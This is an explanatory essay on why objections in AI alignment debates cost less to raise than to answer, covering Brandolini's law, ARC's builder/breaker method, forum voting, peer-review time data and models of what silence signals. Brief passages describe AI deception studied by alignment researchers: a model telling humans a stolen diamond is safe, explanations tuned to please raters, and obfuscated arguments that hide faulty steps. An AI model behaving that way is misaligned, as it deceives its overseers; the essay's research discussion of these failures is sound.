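# The cost of raising and answering objections in AI alignment debates

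## Why an objection can cost less than its answer

AI alignment is the field that tries to make advanced AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of its work starts with someone proposing a plan, method or argument for making such systems safe. Critics then raise objections, which can be questions, alleged gaps, counterexamples or arguments that would count against the proposal if left unanswered. Writing an objection often takes minutes, while answering it can take hours. Proposers have limited time, so many objections go unanswered, and onlookers can see that they do.

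In an invented case, a proposer posts a training scheme on a forum. Under the scheme, an AI model writes a plain-language explanation of each action before taking it. A second model, trained on human ratings, scores the explanation, and the system blocks any action whose explanation scores badly. Within the hour a critic comments, "What stops the model from learning to write explanations that score well instead of true ones?"

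It is a good question, and it took perhaps a minute to type. To answer it in full, the proposer first has to define "true", which the critic could leave undefined because every reader has a rough idea of what it means. An explanation could be true of the computation that produced the action, or it could merely give reasons that would justify the action, and the scheme might handle one and fail on the other. The answer then needs an example: a particular action, a false explanation that would please a human rater, and an account of how the second model catches it. An example chosen by the proposer proves little, so somebody would also have to plant explanations known to be false and count how many get through. The writing would take an afternoon, and the experiments possibly weeks. The cost ratio, meaning the time needed to answer an objection to most onlookers' satisfaction divided by the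 time needed to write the objection, is large here on any reasonable guess.

### Brandolini's law and the Gish gallop

People who notice this imbalance usually quote one of two sayings. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, published the first in January 2013, writing that the energy it takes to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger than to produce it". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but Brandolini hadn't measured the difference. According to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, he had the idea while watching a journalist and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a television talk show. The saying spread after someone photographed one of his conference slides in May 2014 and posted the picture on Twitter.

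The second saying, "Gish gallop", is older. Eugenie Scott coined it to describe the style of Duane Gish, a creationist who toured the debating circuit. A debater who uses it talks for 45 minutes or an hour and makes more claims than anyone could rebut in the time left. Scott directed the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, and in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994) she warned biologists against debating creationists on stage.

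Scott also explained why each claim takes so much work to answer. Suppose the creationist says, in one simple sentence, that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionist, has admitted that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The biologist must explain that Gould was writing about how fast evolution happens, not doubting that it does, and that a scientist's fame does not settle a question, all to an audience that may know very little biology. Scott partly blamed the format. On radio, Scott could interrupt Gish at the first bad step and ask what followed from it. For the stage, Scott suggested single topics, with ten minutes for one side, five for the rebuttal and two for a last word.

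Both sayings began as complaints about people who were careless with the truth or indifferent to it, and people still commonly use them that way. Scientific American (2024), writing about that year's presidential debate, described the Gish gallop as "an avalanche of nonsense presented as fact". Scott's own later definition, from a newspaper column that NCSE (2023) summarized, is more careful. Scott called it pouring out a ton of information, "accurate or not", that the opponent cannot refute in the time available.

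Those three words matter a good deal for alignment debates, because a true claim can be as quick to state as a false one and as slow to deal with. The two sayings describe the effort involved, which doesn't show who is right. A proposer who calls a critic's twelve points a Gish gallop, meaning that the points are bad, has asserted this without giving the replies needed to show it.

### Why one sound objection can be enough

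Most critics of alignment proposals seem to be sincere and tend to want what the proposer wants, and some of them are right. But even a sincere objection can take less work to raise than to answer, partly because a safety proposal usually claims that a system will behave acceptably in every situation in some large set. To defend that claim, the proposer has to account for the whole set, including situations nobody has thought of, while the critic only has to find one situation where the system fails.

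Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), based his research method on this asymmetry. In *My research methodology*, he describes alternating between devising a plausible alignment algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails. One attraction is speed, since it is often easier to find a single failure story than to work out how the algorithm would behave in practice.

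Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set the method out as a game between a builder and a breaker. Their test problem concerns an AI that guards a diamond. Humans judge its plans by looking at the camera footage that a prediction model expects each plan to produce. If a plan works by tampering with the camera, the prediction model in some sense knows this and the humans do not, so the problem is to train the model to report what it knows. A round of the game runs like this:

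1. The builder proposes a training strategy. The simplest is to train the model to answer questions in easy cases, where humans are sure of the truth, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder says what the model ought to learn in that world.
4. The breaker names something bad that it could learn instead. Here the candidate is a model that gives whatever answer a human watching the footage would believe. In the easy cases its answers match an honest model's exactly. In the hard ones it reports that a stolen diamond is still in place.
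5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible, or ask for more detail until an inconsistency turns up. If that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

Under the standard Christiano and colleagues chose, one failing case is enough to rule out a strategy, however unlikely the case may be. They chose it because they feared that a method that works on human-level AI might break soon afterwards, with too little time to find another. But they also thought that even some of the simplest approaches would probably have a role in a practical attempt at alignment. An exotic counterexample does much less damage to a claim to make disaster less likely than to a claim to have solved the problem. Whether an objection defeats a proposal therefore depends on what the proposer claimed, and critics and proposers who have not settled that point can argue for a long time without disagreeing about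 any fact.

Checking an objection takes longer than thinking of it, even when the same sympathetic expert does both. Christiano gives an example involving imitative generalization, a scheme that searches for a model of the world that humans can understand and that still predicts the data well. In the failure story, the AI models the world atom by atom, and nothing in the training ties the atoms to the things people care about. The story turned out to be impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. Christiano then replaced the atoms with a model that was simpler but still alien to humans, and the problem returned. A proposer who had correctly rebutted only the first version would still have had this problem to solve.

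In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, both players want a robust plan, but the breaker guards against accepting one that fails and the builder against discarding one that works. *an exercise to build intuitions on agi risk* recommends that newcomers practice alternating between the two roles. Most young scientists learn by watching their ideas fail in the laboratory, but people studying a technology that did not yet exist could not test their ideas that way.

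Objecting can also take more effort than answering. A vague proposal is easy to write and hard to refute, because the critic has to guess what it means and the proposer can always say that the guess was wrong. In ARC's game, the breaker first tries to defeat a whole category of strategies. If that proves difficult, the builder has to fill in details, which makes the breaker's job easier. Without a rule like this, Brandolini's law works against the critic, who has to put more effort into refuting a proposal than the proposer put into writing it.

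A good counterexample can also save a critic a lot of work by defeating many proposals at once. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions to the diamond problem and received 197 proposals. It grouped about 90 percent of them into families by the counterexample that defeated them. Proposals in one family rewarded the model for giving answers that varied with what was actually happening. The counterexample to that whole family was that the model could use its internal state as a source of random numbers and pick any story that fitted the footage. ARC gave 32 prizes to proposals that got past every counterexample it had already listed. It also warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value, so a counterexample did not always settle whether a proposal was useful.

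### Four kinds of objection

Objections differ in what they ask of the proposer, and this affects the cost more than their length does.

An example of a request for clarification is "Does the second model see the action, or only the explanation?" A proposer who has thought the scheme through can answer it in a sentence. If the proposer does not know, the question has exposed an unfinished part of the plan, which the proposer must finish before answering.

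An alleged gap is something that a critic says the proposal fails to handle. *Alignment Game Tree*, an unsigned working document that lists schemes with objections beneath them, contains a typical example. Under a plan to learn human values with one model and use the result to train another, a critic wrote that this "Does not solve inner alignment by itself". Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that a trained model pursues the goal its training rewarded. The proposer can supply the missing piece, argue that the scheme does not need it, or agree and say that the scheme was meant only as one part of a larger plan. Agreeing is quick, but supplying the missing piece may take a research program. Of the four kinds of objection, this one probably demands the most work from the proposer relative to the critic, who need not show that the gap would lead to any particular failure.

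An objection phrased as a question is not always a request for clarification. Another objection to the same plan is "How do we know we've trained this properly?" Rewording the plan would not answer it, because the critic is asking for a test that nobody has described.

A concrete counterexample requires more work from the critic. Christiano and colleagues required the critic, whom they called the breaker, to argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew the answer was wrong. An objection that meets such conditions takes longer to write, but it gives the proposer something definite to examine. The proposer can look for an inconsistency in the scenario, show that the system would behave well in it, change the scheme, or narrow the claim.

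A long list of objections combines several of these, and the proposer has to sort it before answering anything. Such a list can be sincere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, published one partly because readers have different reasons for optimism and each wants their own addressed first. Christiano's reply was also a list, of agreements and disagreements, and Longterm Wiki's copy of its opening includes the words "Not exhaustive". The items on a list may also overlap, as the proposals in ARC's contest did, so that one answer can address several.

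### Where the debates happen

Much of this debate takes place in comment threads on two linked websites. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about human reasoning, and AI has since become a main subject. The same team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 for established researchers. The Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 Q&A page, put the number of members who could post without review at between 50 and 100. It also offered the site's "distributed rating of quality" as an alternative to journal peer review. Anything new on the Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, and Forum members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Forum, according to its *welcome and faq*. A specialist's proposal is therefore open to criticism from many more people than the specialist's colleagues. Researchers still accept this arrangement. The Alignment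 Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a recent account of its current work on estimating a model's behavior from its inner workings, directs readers to both sites for comments.

Votes, which the sites call karma, decide how prominent a post or comment becomes. LessWrong asks users to vote up what they want to see more of. Users can cast a strong vote when they feel strongly, and votes count for more when they come from users who have received more votes themselves. Comments also have a separate score for agreement, so readers can mark an objection as both worth reading and wrong. Moderators review each newcomer's first contribution before it goes live, and they can limit how often a user posts.

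Voting for an objection takes one click, which is even less effort than writing it. A one-line comment can rise to the top of a thread before anyone, including its author, has worked out whether it is right. A separate agreement score helps a little, but it records how many readers found the objection convincing, and most of them will not have worked that out either. In LessWrong's guide for new users, the agreement score applied only to comments, so readers could score their agreement with an objection but not with the post it responded to.

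Papers also draw objections, both in later papers and in peer review. In peer review, a handful of reviewers write to the authors, often under a deadline, and an editor or program chair decides whether the replies are good enough, a job that nobody has on a forum.

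## Estimating the time on each side

Three people have given figures for the difference in effort between objecting and answering, and the highest figure is twelve times the lowest. Brandolini's tenfold figure is the best known, but he didn't measure it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the guess that bears most directly on alignment debates. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, a 2025 post about his decision to ban a prolific critic, he guessed that answering a critical comment well enough for most readers to accept the answer usually takes about five times as long as writing the comment. (His sentence reverses the two times, but the surrounding argument makes clear that he thinks answering takes longer.) This is the cost ratio defined above. Habryka had headed the site for about seven years and had seen many such threads. But in almost every one of those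 years he had also spent around a hundred hours on a single commenter, so the threads he remembers best are probably worse than most.

Duncan Sabien, an essayist who has often posted on LessWrong, used much steeper figures in *Obligated to Respond*. Someone who spends ten seconds on a bad comment can take up ten minutes of another person's time, a ratio of sixty to one. Sabien was explaining Brandolini's law, which puts the ratio at about ten to one, so the figures are best read as an illustration. Elsewhere in the essay, answering a comment takes an hour.

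Jeff Yates, a disinformation journalist at Radio-Canada, checked a YouTube video about COVID-19 in which a pineapple importer made many separate claims. Yates said the video took 15 minutes to make and three days to check, which is a ratio of 96 to one if he worked eight hours a day. He knew first-hand how long the checking took, but he could only estimate how long the video took to make, and his estimate probably leaves out the time the importer spent collecting the claims.

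### Hours spent on peer review

Academic peer review supplies more data, though mostly on the critics' time. *A billion-dollar donation* collected surveys in which reviewers reported averages of 8.5 hours (2008) and 6 hours (2009) per review, and a median of 5 hours (2016). Reviewers surveyed for *Scientific sinkhole* reported about 4 hours for a first review and 2 for a second review of the same paper. At three journals in 2022 and 2023, the median was 3 hours, according to *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers’ recommendations*. People tend to overestimate how long they work, so the true times may be lower.

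The average review in one large database was about 390 words long. Typing that takes far less than five hours, so most of a reviewer's time must go into reading and thinking. The same is true of a good forum comment. The critic in the invented case typed a question in a minute, but only after reading the proposal and seeing where it might fail.

The available figures for the authors' side are mostly in calendar days. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* found that authors take an average of 39 days to revise a paper when a journal asks them to, and 33 in mathematics and computer science, though the manuscript can lie untouched for most of that time. *Should conferences have a rebuttal phase?*, from SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, describes authors spending several days on a rebuttal, the short reply that some conferences allow before deciding on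 a paper.

These figures support only a rough calculation. If three reviewers spend five hours each and one author spends three eight-hour days on the rebuttal, the author spends 24 hours and the reviewers spend 15. That ratio of 1.6 to one is well below Habryka's guess. If we count only the reviewers' typing time, at half an hour each, the ratio rises to 16 to one. This choice alone could explain much of the disagreement between the published guesses. A reader who has already finished a post and is deciding whether to comment needs to consider only the typing time. An estimate of how much work a debate took from each side should also include the reading.

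### Where the answering time goes

People answering an objection spend some of their time working out what the critic meant. For *Supporting Reviewing Reviews*, Au Yeung, Stark and colleagues interviewed 14 human-computer interaction researchers about how they had handled reviews of their own papers. The interviewees put considerable effort into understanding why a reviewer had made a comment and what unstated worry lay behind it. They also tracked the issues and divided them among co-authors by hand, using spreadsheets and shared notes.

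*Technical Paper Rebuttals Aren't Just For "Factual Errors"* (2020), a researcher's advice on replying to reviewers, gives the example of a paper that reviewers wanted to reject because it had unimpressive scores on a standard metric. The scores were unimpressive, so the authors had no factual error to correct. They had to infer that the reviewers trusted the metric, and then argue that it was misleading.

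The intent of a forum question can be harder to judge than that of a review. As Habryka points out, a politely worded question may express curiosity or may be meant to expose a flaw. Tone of voice usually makes the intent clear in a mathematics seminar, but readers of a comment thread have only the text. A careful author therefore answers both the question and the criticism it may imply.

Supplying evidence can take much longer than interpretation. In the fact-check of the pineapple importer, for example, Yates had to telephone experts and transcribe the interviews before writing anything. Academic authors comply much more readily with requests that take little work. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* found that authors changed their manuscripts in response to 81.8 percent of the comments that called for a response, including 93.8 percent of requests to reword something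 but only 37.2 percent of requests for additional or alternative analyses. When they declined to make a change, they usually explained why. The extra work is a likely reason for the difference, though some authors may have thought the analyses unnecessary. An alignment proposer who is asked how anyone would know that a model had trained properly faces the more time-consuming kind of request.

The answer also has to satisfy onlookers. A critic who knows the field might accept a single sentence, but newcomers need the background as well. According to SIGOPS, experienced authors often write two replies in one, with the most important points inside the word limit, followed by a detailed answer to every reviewer. Authors also tend to use whatever space they have. CHI 2020's *The Effect of Rebuttals*, which covers a large conference on human-computer interaction, counted 2,275 rebuttals with a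 median length of 4,933 characters, just under the limit of 5,000. They totaled almost 1.8 million words, or about 790 words each. The average score rose from 2.63 to 2.79, but 931 of the papers had no change in their average score. An analysis of five conferences in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, concluded that the effect on decisions did not seem to justify the authors' and reviewers' effort.

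Follow-ups also take time, but peer review limits them with a deadline. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, authors received their 2025 reviews on November 12 and usually put their whole rebuttal into the first message, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025). Reviewers were most active on November 25 and 26, close to the deadline, which left little time for another round. A forum thread has no such deadline, and it can branch, so a proposer may face follow-ups from several people at once.

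### A simple model of the workload

Suppose a proposal attracts *n* objections and each answer takes *a* hours. Each answer also has a chance *p* of drawing a new objection, which takes just as long to answer and may draw another in turn. An original objection then needs one answer for certain, a second with chance *p*, a third with chance *p*², and so on. The sum 1 + *p* + *p*² + … equals 1/(1 − *p*), so the expected total is:

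*n* · *a* / (1 − *p*) hours

If 20 objections take 12 minutes each to write, writing them all takes 4 hours. At Habryka's ratio of five to one, each answer takes an hour, so answering every objection once takes 20 hours. If half of all answers draw a new objection that also has to be answered, the expected total is 40 hours. A proposer with 10 hours can answer about five of the original objections and their follow-ups, or answer ten once and ignore any follow-ups.

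| Chance that an answer draws a new objection | Expected hours for 20 objections | Share that 10 hours covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 27 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 5% |

Critics also have to write the follow-ups. In the example they write about 20 more, which takes another 4 hours at 12 minutes each, so the ratio over the whole debate is still five to one. But the critics can split their 8 hours. If 20 people raised one objection each, the average critic has spent 24 minutes, while the proposer has spent a working week. None of these critics has behaved badly, and none can easily see how much work the group has caused.

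The formula also shows when a longer answer saves time. If each answer takes an hour and *p* is 0.5, each original objection takes two hours on average. With 90-minute answers, the average is still two hours if *p* falls to 0.25, and less if *p* falls further. Spending the extra half hour answering the obvious follow-up in advance can therefore save time overall, but spending it polishing the prose probably won't.

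Some of the assumptions are rough. Critics may lose interest, which makes *p* fall as a thread goes on. One answer may also draw several new objections, in which case *p* has to be the average number of new objections per answer. If that average reaches one, the expected total has no limit and the debate ends only when somebody stops. Objections also overlap, so *n* should count distinct points rather than comments.

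Answers also don't all take the same time. If nineteen answers take half an hour each and one takes ten and a half hours, the average is still an hour, but the proposer could give a first answer to the nineteen in nine and a half hours.

### When criticism takes longer

Suppose a critic spends three hours making sense of a vague proposal and writing an objection, and the proposer replies in five minutes that the critic has misread it. If onlookers accept that reply, objecting took 36 times as long as answering. The workload formula applies to the critic here, with *p* as the chance that the proposer replies this way and the critic has to try again.

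Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, expected this kind of exchange when Wei Dai asked him for criticism. Dai is a computer scientist who writes about the philosophical side of AI safety. One of his posts listed thirty items, many with links to short posts of his own. Dai told Ngo that he was too lazy and had too many other interests to write long papers answering every possible counterargument. He proposed to find out which objections readers actually had and amend his posts to address them.

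Ngo doubted that this would work. He thought an argument that nobody had explained thoroughly would probably rest on subtly mistaken concepts. Ngo would raise an objection, and Dai would reply that he had not claimed that, that his argument already assumed the opposite, or that the objection made no sense in his framework. Ngo expected this to happen a dozen times or more for a single argument. He had recently done this with a researcher whose views were much closer to his own, and it had taken a huge amount of time to get close to agreement. Even then, Dai would have fixed only the faults that Ngo could spot. Ngo compared "patching your way to good arguments" to making an AI system safe by fixing one fault after another.

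In the model, if arguments average a dozen rounds, *p* is about 0.92. Thirty arguments would then involve 360 objections, and at 20 minutes each, Ngo would have spent three working weeks on them.

Ngo offered to try the method on one argument and asked Dai to choose one that was especially worth the effort. He said a list of thirty made it hard to know where to start, and its length suggested that the average item was weak. When another participant asked what he would prefer, Ngo said Dai should write a post that made a more compelling case by itself, or ideally a series of posts or a paper. Dai sent links to three short posts and suggested Ngo either respond briefly to each or pick one.

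Ngo responded to all three:

- The first post argued that advanced AI would greatly increase economies of scale. Ngo expected differences in intelligence between AI systems to matter more than savings on coordination. He also asked how anyone would know that an AI was aligned before giving it all of an organization's resources.
- The second was about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Ngo could not tell what Dai meant by "philosophy", because most of the descriptions fitted any kind of reasoning, including choosing a move in chess.
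- In the third, Dai warned that even well-meaning AI systems could put people in situations where their values stopped giving sensible answers. Ngo asked what that would look like. He found the second half of the post sensible, but thought it needed a lot more work to show a risk to humanity's existence.

Ngo also gave a general reason for doubt, which was that someone a thousand years ago might have called progress on "metatheology" the most important task in the world. He wanted a description of metaphilosophy so clear that nobody could have described metatheology as clearly without noticing that the idea was confused. He admitted that this standard might be too high.

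Another reader took up the question about values, asking Ngo to imagine receiving unlimited power before he had sorted out his conflicting moral intuitions. This answer did draw a new objection from Ngo, that he could not do wrong by his own standards if those standards no longer applied. Meanwhile, somebody had strongly downvoted two of Dai's comments, one of which fell from 5 points to 0, and participants wrote several more comments wondering why. Ngo said he had not done it and appreciated the effort Dai put into the subject, but he could see how a reader might think Ngo was asking for rigor and Dai was refusing it.

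Dai wanted to hear objections before spending time writing the arguments out in full, while Ngo wanted to read the full arguments before spending time working out his objections. Dai's plan would have saved him from answering objections that nobody held. But Ngo's complaint seems stronger, because Dai could explain what he meant with less effort than any reader would need to guess it.

Years later, Dai described the critic's position himself in a comment on Habryka's post. A critic who thinks a post has a fatal flaw can't be sure, because the author may have a good defense. If the critic writes the argument out carefully, readers will soon forget it along with the post if it is right, but it will stay up as a public embarrassment if it is wrong. Dai thought a quick "clarifying" question made more sense, though even that was rarely worth the trouble. If he is right, critics have the most incentive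 to raise the objections that take the least effort to write, and the author still has to answer them.

Others disagreed with Dai. One commenter listed critiques that had earned him recognition. One of them took him about an hour, and he thought a better writer could have finished it in five minutes. Dai's claim is about typical posts, so a few successful critiques don't refute it.

Some critics never write down their objections. In an earlier discussion, Dai worried that Paul Christiano's approach to alignment looked better than that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) only because it had received less scrutiny. He estimated that it had been discussed online at most a tenth as much as MIRI's. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their criticisms.

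### Proposals that are cheap to make

In some fields a critic can settle the matter quickly. Dai gives an example in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, a 2025 post warning against overconfidence in one's own philosophical ideas. As an intern in a company's cryptography department, he had to test a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should be impossible to predict. He had no experience with that kind of code-breaking, but he soon found a clean attack, and the inventor abandoned the design.

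Dai says such an attack is rarely possible against philosophical ideas, including many of those behind alignment proposals. A critic can usually show only that an idea has a strange consequence, which its defender can accept. Dai tried to change people's minds this way and almost always failed. Such a critic may spend many hours without settling the dispute.

Even in cryptography, critics could judge a design quickly only after a great deal of earlier work. In a discussion of whether alignment proposals are easier to evaluate than to produce, one participant thought it obvious that people recognize a good cipher more easily than they invent one. Another replied that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, might have taken a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning how to recognize a good cipher. Both can be right, because testing a new cipher takes fairly little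 effort once people know the main attacks. Alignment critics have less earlier work to draw on, although for the diamond problem, ARC's list of counterexamples gave them known failures to test proposals against.

People also keep proposing new ideas. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that anyone can think of ways to align a language model, such as choosing its training data more carefully or having copies of the model debate each other. Putting any one of them into a product might take a whole team, and it is hard to judge beforehand whether it will work at scale. In a reply to Dai's post, a writer who wanted to base ethics on evolutionary psychology similarly admitted that plausible hypotheses in that field are easy to invent but very slow and expensive to test.

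### What language models change

Language models can reduce the time needed to write a proposal, an objection or an answer. The effect on the ratio depends on which of these times falls most. Suppose a model cuts the time to write an objection from 12 minutes to one, and the time to write an answer from an hour to 20 minutes. Answers now take a third as long, but the ratio of answering time to objection-writing time has risen from five to twenty. If critics also raise three times as many objections because they are easier to write, the proposer spends as much time answering as before.

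LessWrong has responded by refusing some of this writing. *Coordinate Systems and Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, submitted in November 2025, replied to Dai with a model of how people think on several levels at once. The author disclosed that a language model had helped with the draft, and took responsibility for every claim after reviewing and editing the text. The site rejected it, citing a ban on work that a language model had written, co-written or heavily assisted, and "Insufficient Quality for AI Content". A moderator can apply the ban in seconds when the author has admitted using a model, whereas judging quality takes at least some reading. The ban saves readers from working through long arguments that took little effort to produce, but it also gives authors a reason to hide a model's help and can exclude sound arguments along with weak ones.

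In peer review, toolmakers seem to have helped reviewers before authors. Au Yeung and colleagues cite several projects that use language models to help people write reviews, but found little work on helping authors respond to them. In interviews, they showed 14 researchers short videos of imaginary tools for responding to reviews. The researchers welcomed help with tracking issues and linking each comment to the right passage of the paper. They were wary of tools that would interpret a reviewer's intentions or suggest revisions on that basis, because they considered this part of their own scholarly judgment. They would therefore still do the interpretation themselves, which already took much of their effort. Nobody timed them using a working tool.

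Answering faster also saves less time than it appears to if the answers are worse. In the earlier example, an answer took an hour and had an even chance of drawing a follow-up, so each original objection took two hours on average. If a model halves the writing time but its mistakes raise the chance of a follow-up to 0.75, the total is still two hours. A proposer could instead use the model to look for likely follow-ups before posting. If that lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0.25 and takes no extra time, the total falls by a third.

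Critics could use the same help to find flaws they would miss alone. Some alignment researchers hope to evaluate proposals this way. But a model can also produce obfuscated arguments, which are split into so many hard steps that even a critic who knows the conclusion is wrong can't find the faulty step.

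## Predicting what onlookers will infer from silence

A proposer who has ten hours to write answers that would take forty will leave many objections unanswered. How much harm this does depends on what readers infer from the missing replies. In *Obligated to Respond* (2025), Duncan Sabien expects that if a hundred people glance at an exchange, ten, twenty or thirty of them will draw some conclusion from the author's silence, for instance that the author has no answer, is wrong or has been cowed. Sabien wrote the essay partly to dispute a claim often made on social media, that a comment is just a comment and its target can ignore it, but agrees that authors are free to walk away and often forget this.

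Sabien guessed the range without counting anyone. If it is roughly right, an author who ignores a comment loses some credibility with onlookers, which Sabien puts at about 10 percent. Accepting that loss can still be better than spending an hour on a reply. Sabien objects to critics who act as though the author had lost nothing by not replying.

Silence can also do harm when nobody takes it to mean the author has lost. A critic may mistake the author's claim for a similar one and reply to that. If nobody corrects the mistake, the discussion moves to the other claim, and people who skim the post come away believing it was the author's. In the invented case from the first section, a commenter might assume that scoring a model's explanations is supposed to make the model honest in everything it does. A reader who knows the proposer is busy and doesn't hold the silence against them could still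 misunderstand the scheme.

Some readers of the essay doubted that leaving criticism unanswered does much harm. One said that he would judge the argument and the counterargument for himself, and that he seldom replied to comments and hadn't seen anything bad come of it. Another often thought less of people who answered criticism angrily, and basically never of people who didn't answer, but had no idea whether other readers felt the same. A third countered that a sizable part of the audience predictably won't judge each argument on its own, or will do it lazily. This commenter said that a controversial post on LessWrong may get some early upvotes, and then its score may swing depending on the comments and who had the last word.

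These reports are compatible. If twenty readers in a hundred hold silence against an author, most readers still don't, and people who write thoughtful comments under an essay about silence are probably not the ones who skim. The swings in votes are weaker evidence than they look, because a post's score should fall when a comment exposes a real mistake.

Sabien thinks critics can easily predict when a comment will put pressure on its author, and can relieve the pressure in a few words, such as an invitation to skip the question if answering would take too long. Sabien doesn't object to critics who want the pressure, so long as they admit to it. (Whether the author then has a duty to reply is a separate dispute.)

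### How much silence should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a careful reader should infer from an author's silence. Suppose an onlooker starts out 70 percent sure that the author has a good answer to an objection. Of 1,000 such authors, 700 have a good answer and 300 don't.

If these authors have plenty of time, most of those with a good answer will give it. Suppose only 5 percent of the 700 authors with a good answer stay silent, compared with 80 percent of the 300 without one. Then 35 of the 275 silent authors have a good answer, so the onlooker's estimate should fall from 70 percent to about 13 percent.

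Now suppose all 1,000 authors are overloaded, and 90 percent of those with a good answer stay silent, as do 95 percent of those without one. The silent group then contains 630 authors with a good answer and 285 without, so the onlooker should still be about 69 percent sure that a silent author has a good answer.

In symbols, if authors with a good answer stay silent with probability *g* and authors without one with probability *b*, the chance that a silent author has a good answer is:

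0.7*g* / (0.7*g* + 0.3*b*)

The strength of silence as evidence depends only on the ratio of *g* to *b*. Authors with plenty of time are sixteen times as likely to be silent when they have no good answer as when they have one, so their silence is strong evidence that they have none. Overloaded authors are silent nearly all the time whether or not they have a good answer, so their silence is almost no evidence.

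An onlooker usually can't tell how busy an author is. The next table combines the two groups, on the assumption that busy authors are as likely as others to have a good answer.

| Onlooker's estimate of the chance that the author is overloaded | Chance of a good answer, given silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 75% | 64% |
| 100% | 69% |

An onlooker who sees a 10 percent chance that a silent author is overloaded should be more than twice as confident in that author as an onlooker who rules it out. Telling readers about the workload can therefore prevent much of the damage that silence does to their confidence in the author, as long as they believe the explanation.

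The protection is weaker if overloaded authors choose what to answer by how good their answers are. Suppose they stay silent on 60 percent of the objections they could answer well and 95 percent of the others. Silence then lowers the onlooker's estimate from 70 percent to about 60. A proposer who replies to nine comments but skips a tenth, posted before most of the others, clearly had some time to reply. Readers can reasonably take that silence more seriously than silence on the whole thread.

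Even when an author's silence is strong evidence that they have no good answer, someone else may have one, and an objection that nobody can answer today may still be mistaken.

### When speaking is free and when it costs something

Economists have studied silence in markets where sellers decide whether to reveal the quality of their goods. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, with each level equally common, and every seller can prove an item's quality for free. Buyers pay what they think an item is worth. If they assumed that an item of unstated quality was average, a 3, everyone selling a 4 or a 5 would reveal its quality. The silent sellers would then have only 1s, 2s and 3s, worth 2 on average, so those with a 3 would reveal theirs too. That would bring the average down to 1.5, and those with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers of the worst items would have nothing to gain by revealing quality,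 so buyers can assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

The argument fails if proof is expensive, as Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983. Their reasoning also applies to debates. Suppose the quality of authors' answers is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an author who writes an answer receives credit equal to its quality. Onlookers credit a silent author with the average quality of the answers that silent authors are holding back. Writing an answer takes time that the author values at 20 points of credit.

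Authors with the best answers will still write them, and there will be some borderline quality *t* below which authors stay silent. The silent authors' answers then range from 0 to *t*, so silence earns *t*/2. An author exactly on the borderline gains as much from writing as from keeping quiet:

*t* − 20 = *t*/2

This gives *t* = 40. Everyone whose answer is worth less than 40 points stays silent and gets 20 points of credit. If writing uses up *c* points instead, the borderline is 2*c* and silent authors get *c*. When *c* is 0, the borderline is 0, as in Grossman and Milgrom's result. When *c* is 50, the borderline reaches 100, so nobody writes. A silent author then gets 50 points, the average for all authors, so onlookers learn nothing from silence.

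A careful onlooker should consider how long an answer would have taken. They can infer more from a proposer's silence when a request for clarification needs only one sentence than when an alleged gap would take weeks of experiments to close.

The model assumes that sellers can prove what they say, which is too favorable a picture of debates. A forum reply may be confident and wrong, so onlookers have to judge the reply as well as notice it. Some authors without a good answer will write a bad one.

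People also infer less from silence than the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silent senders unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

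People in that game thought too well of silence, whereas Sabien worries that people think too badly of it. Both could be right. Revealing the information took the senders no effort, so the receivers had good reason to assume the worst, but an alignment proposer may need an hour to reply. An onlooker who always lowers their opinion of silent people by the same modest amount would be too lenient in the game and too harsh on the forum. Forum readers also rarely find out whether a silent author had an answer, which is the kind of feedback the receivers needed.

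### Experiments on unanswered attacks

The experiments closest to a public debate come from research on science denial. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch of the University of Erfurt published six of them in 2019, with 1,773 participants in all. Five dealt with a vaccine against dysomeria, a fictitious disease, and one with climate change. All participants first heard or read an interview with a science denier. In one script, a Mr Miller argued that nobody should be expected to take a vaccine until it was 100 percent safe.

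One group of participants saw no reply to the denier. A second saw an advocate for science rebut the denier's claims, for example by describing how laboratories check each batch of the vaccine. A third saw the advocate expose the denier's technique by pointing out that no medical product, not even aspirin, is 100 percent safe, so the denier was demanding the impossible. A fourth saw both kinds of reply.

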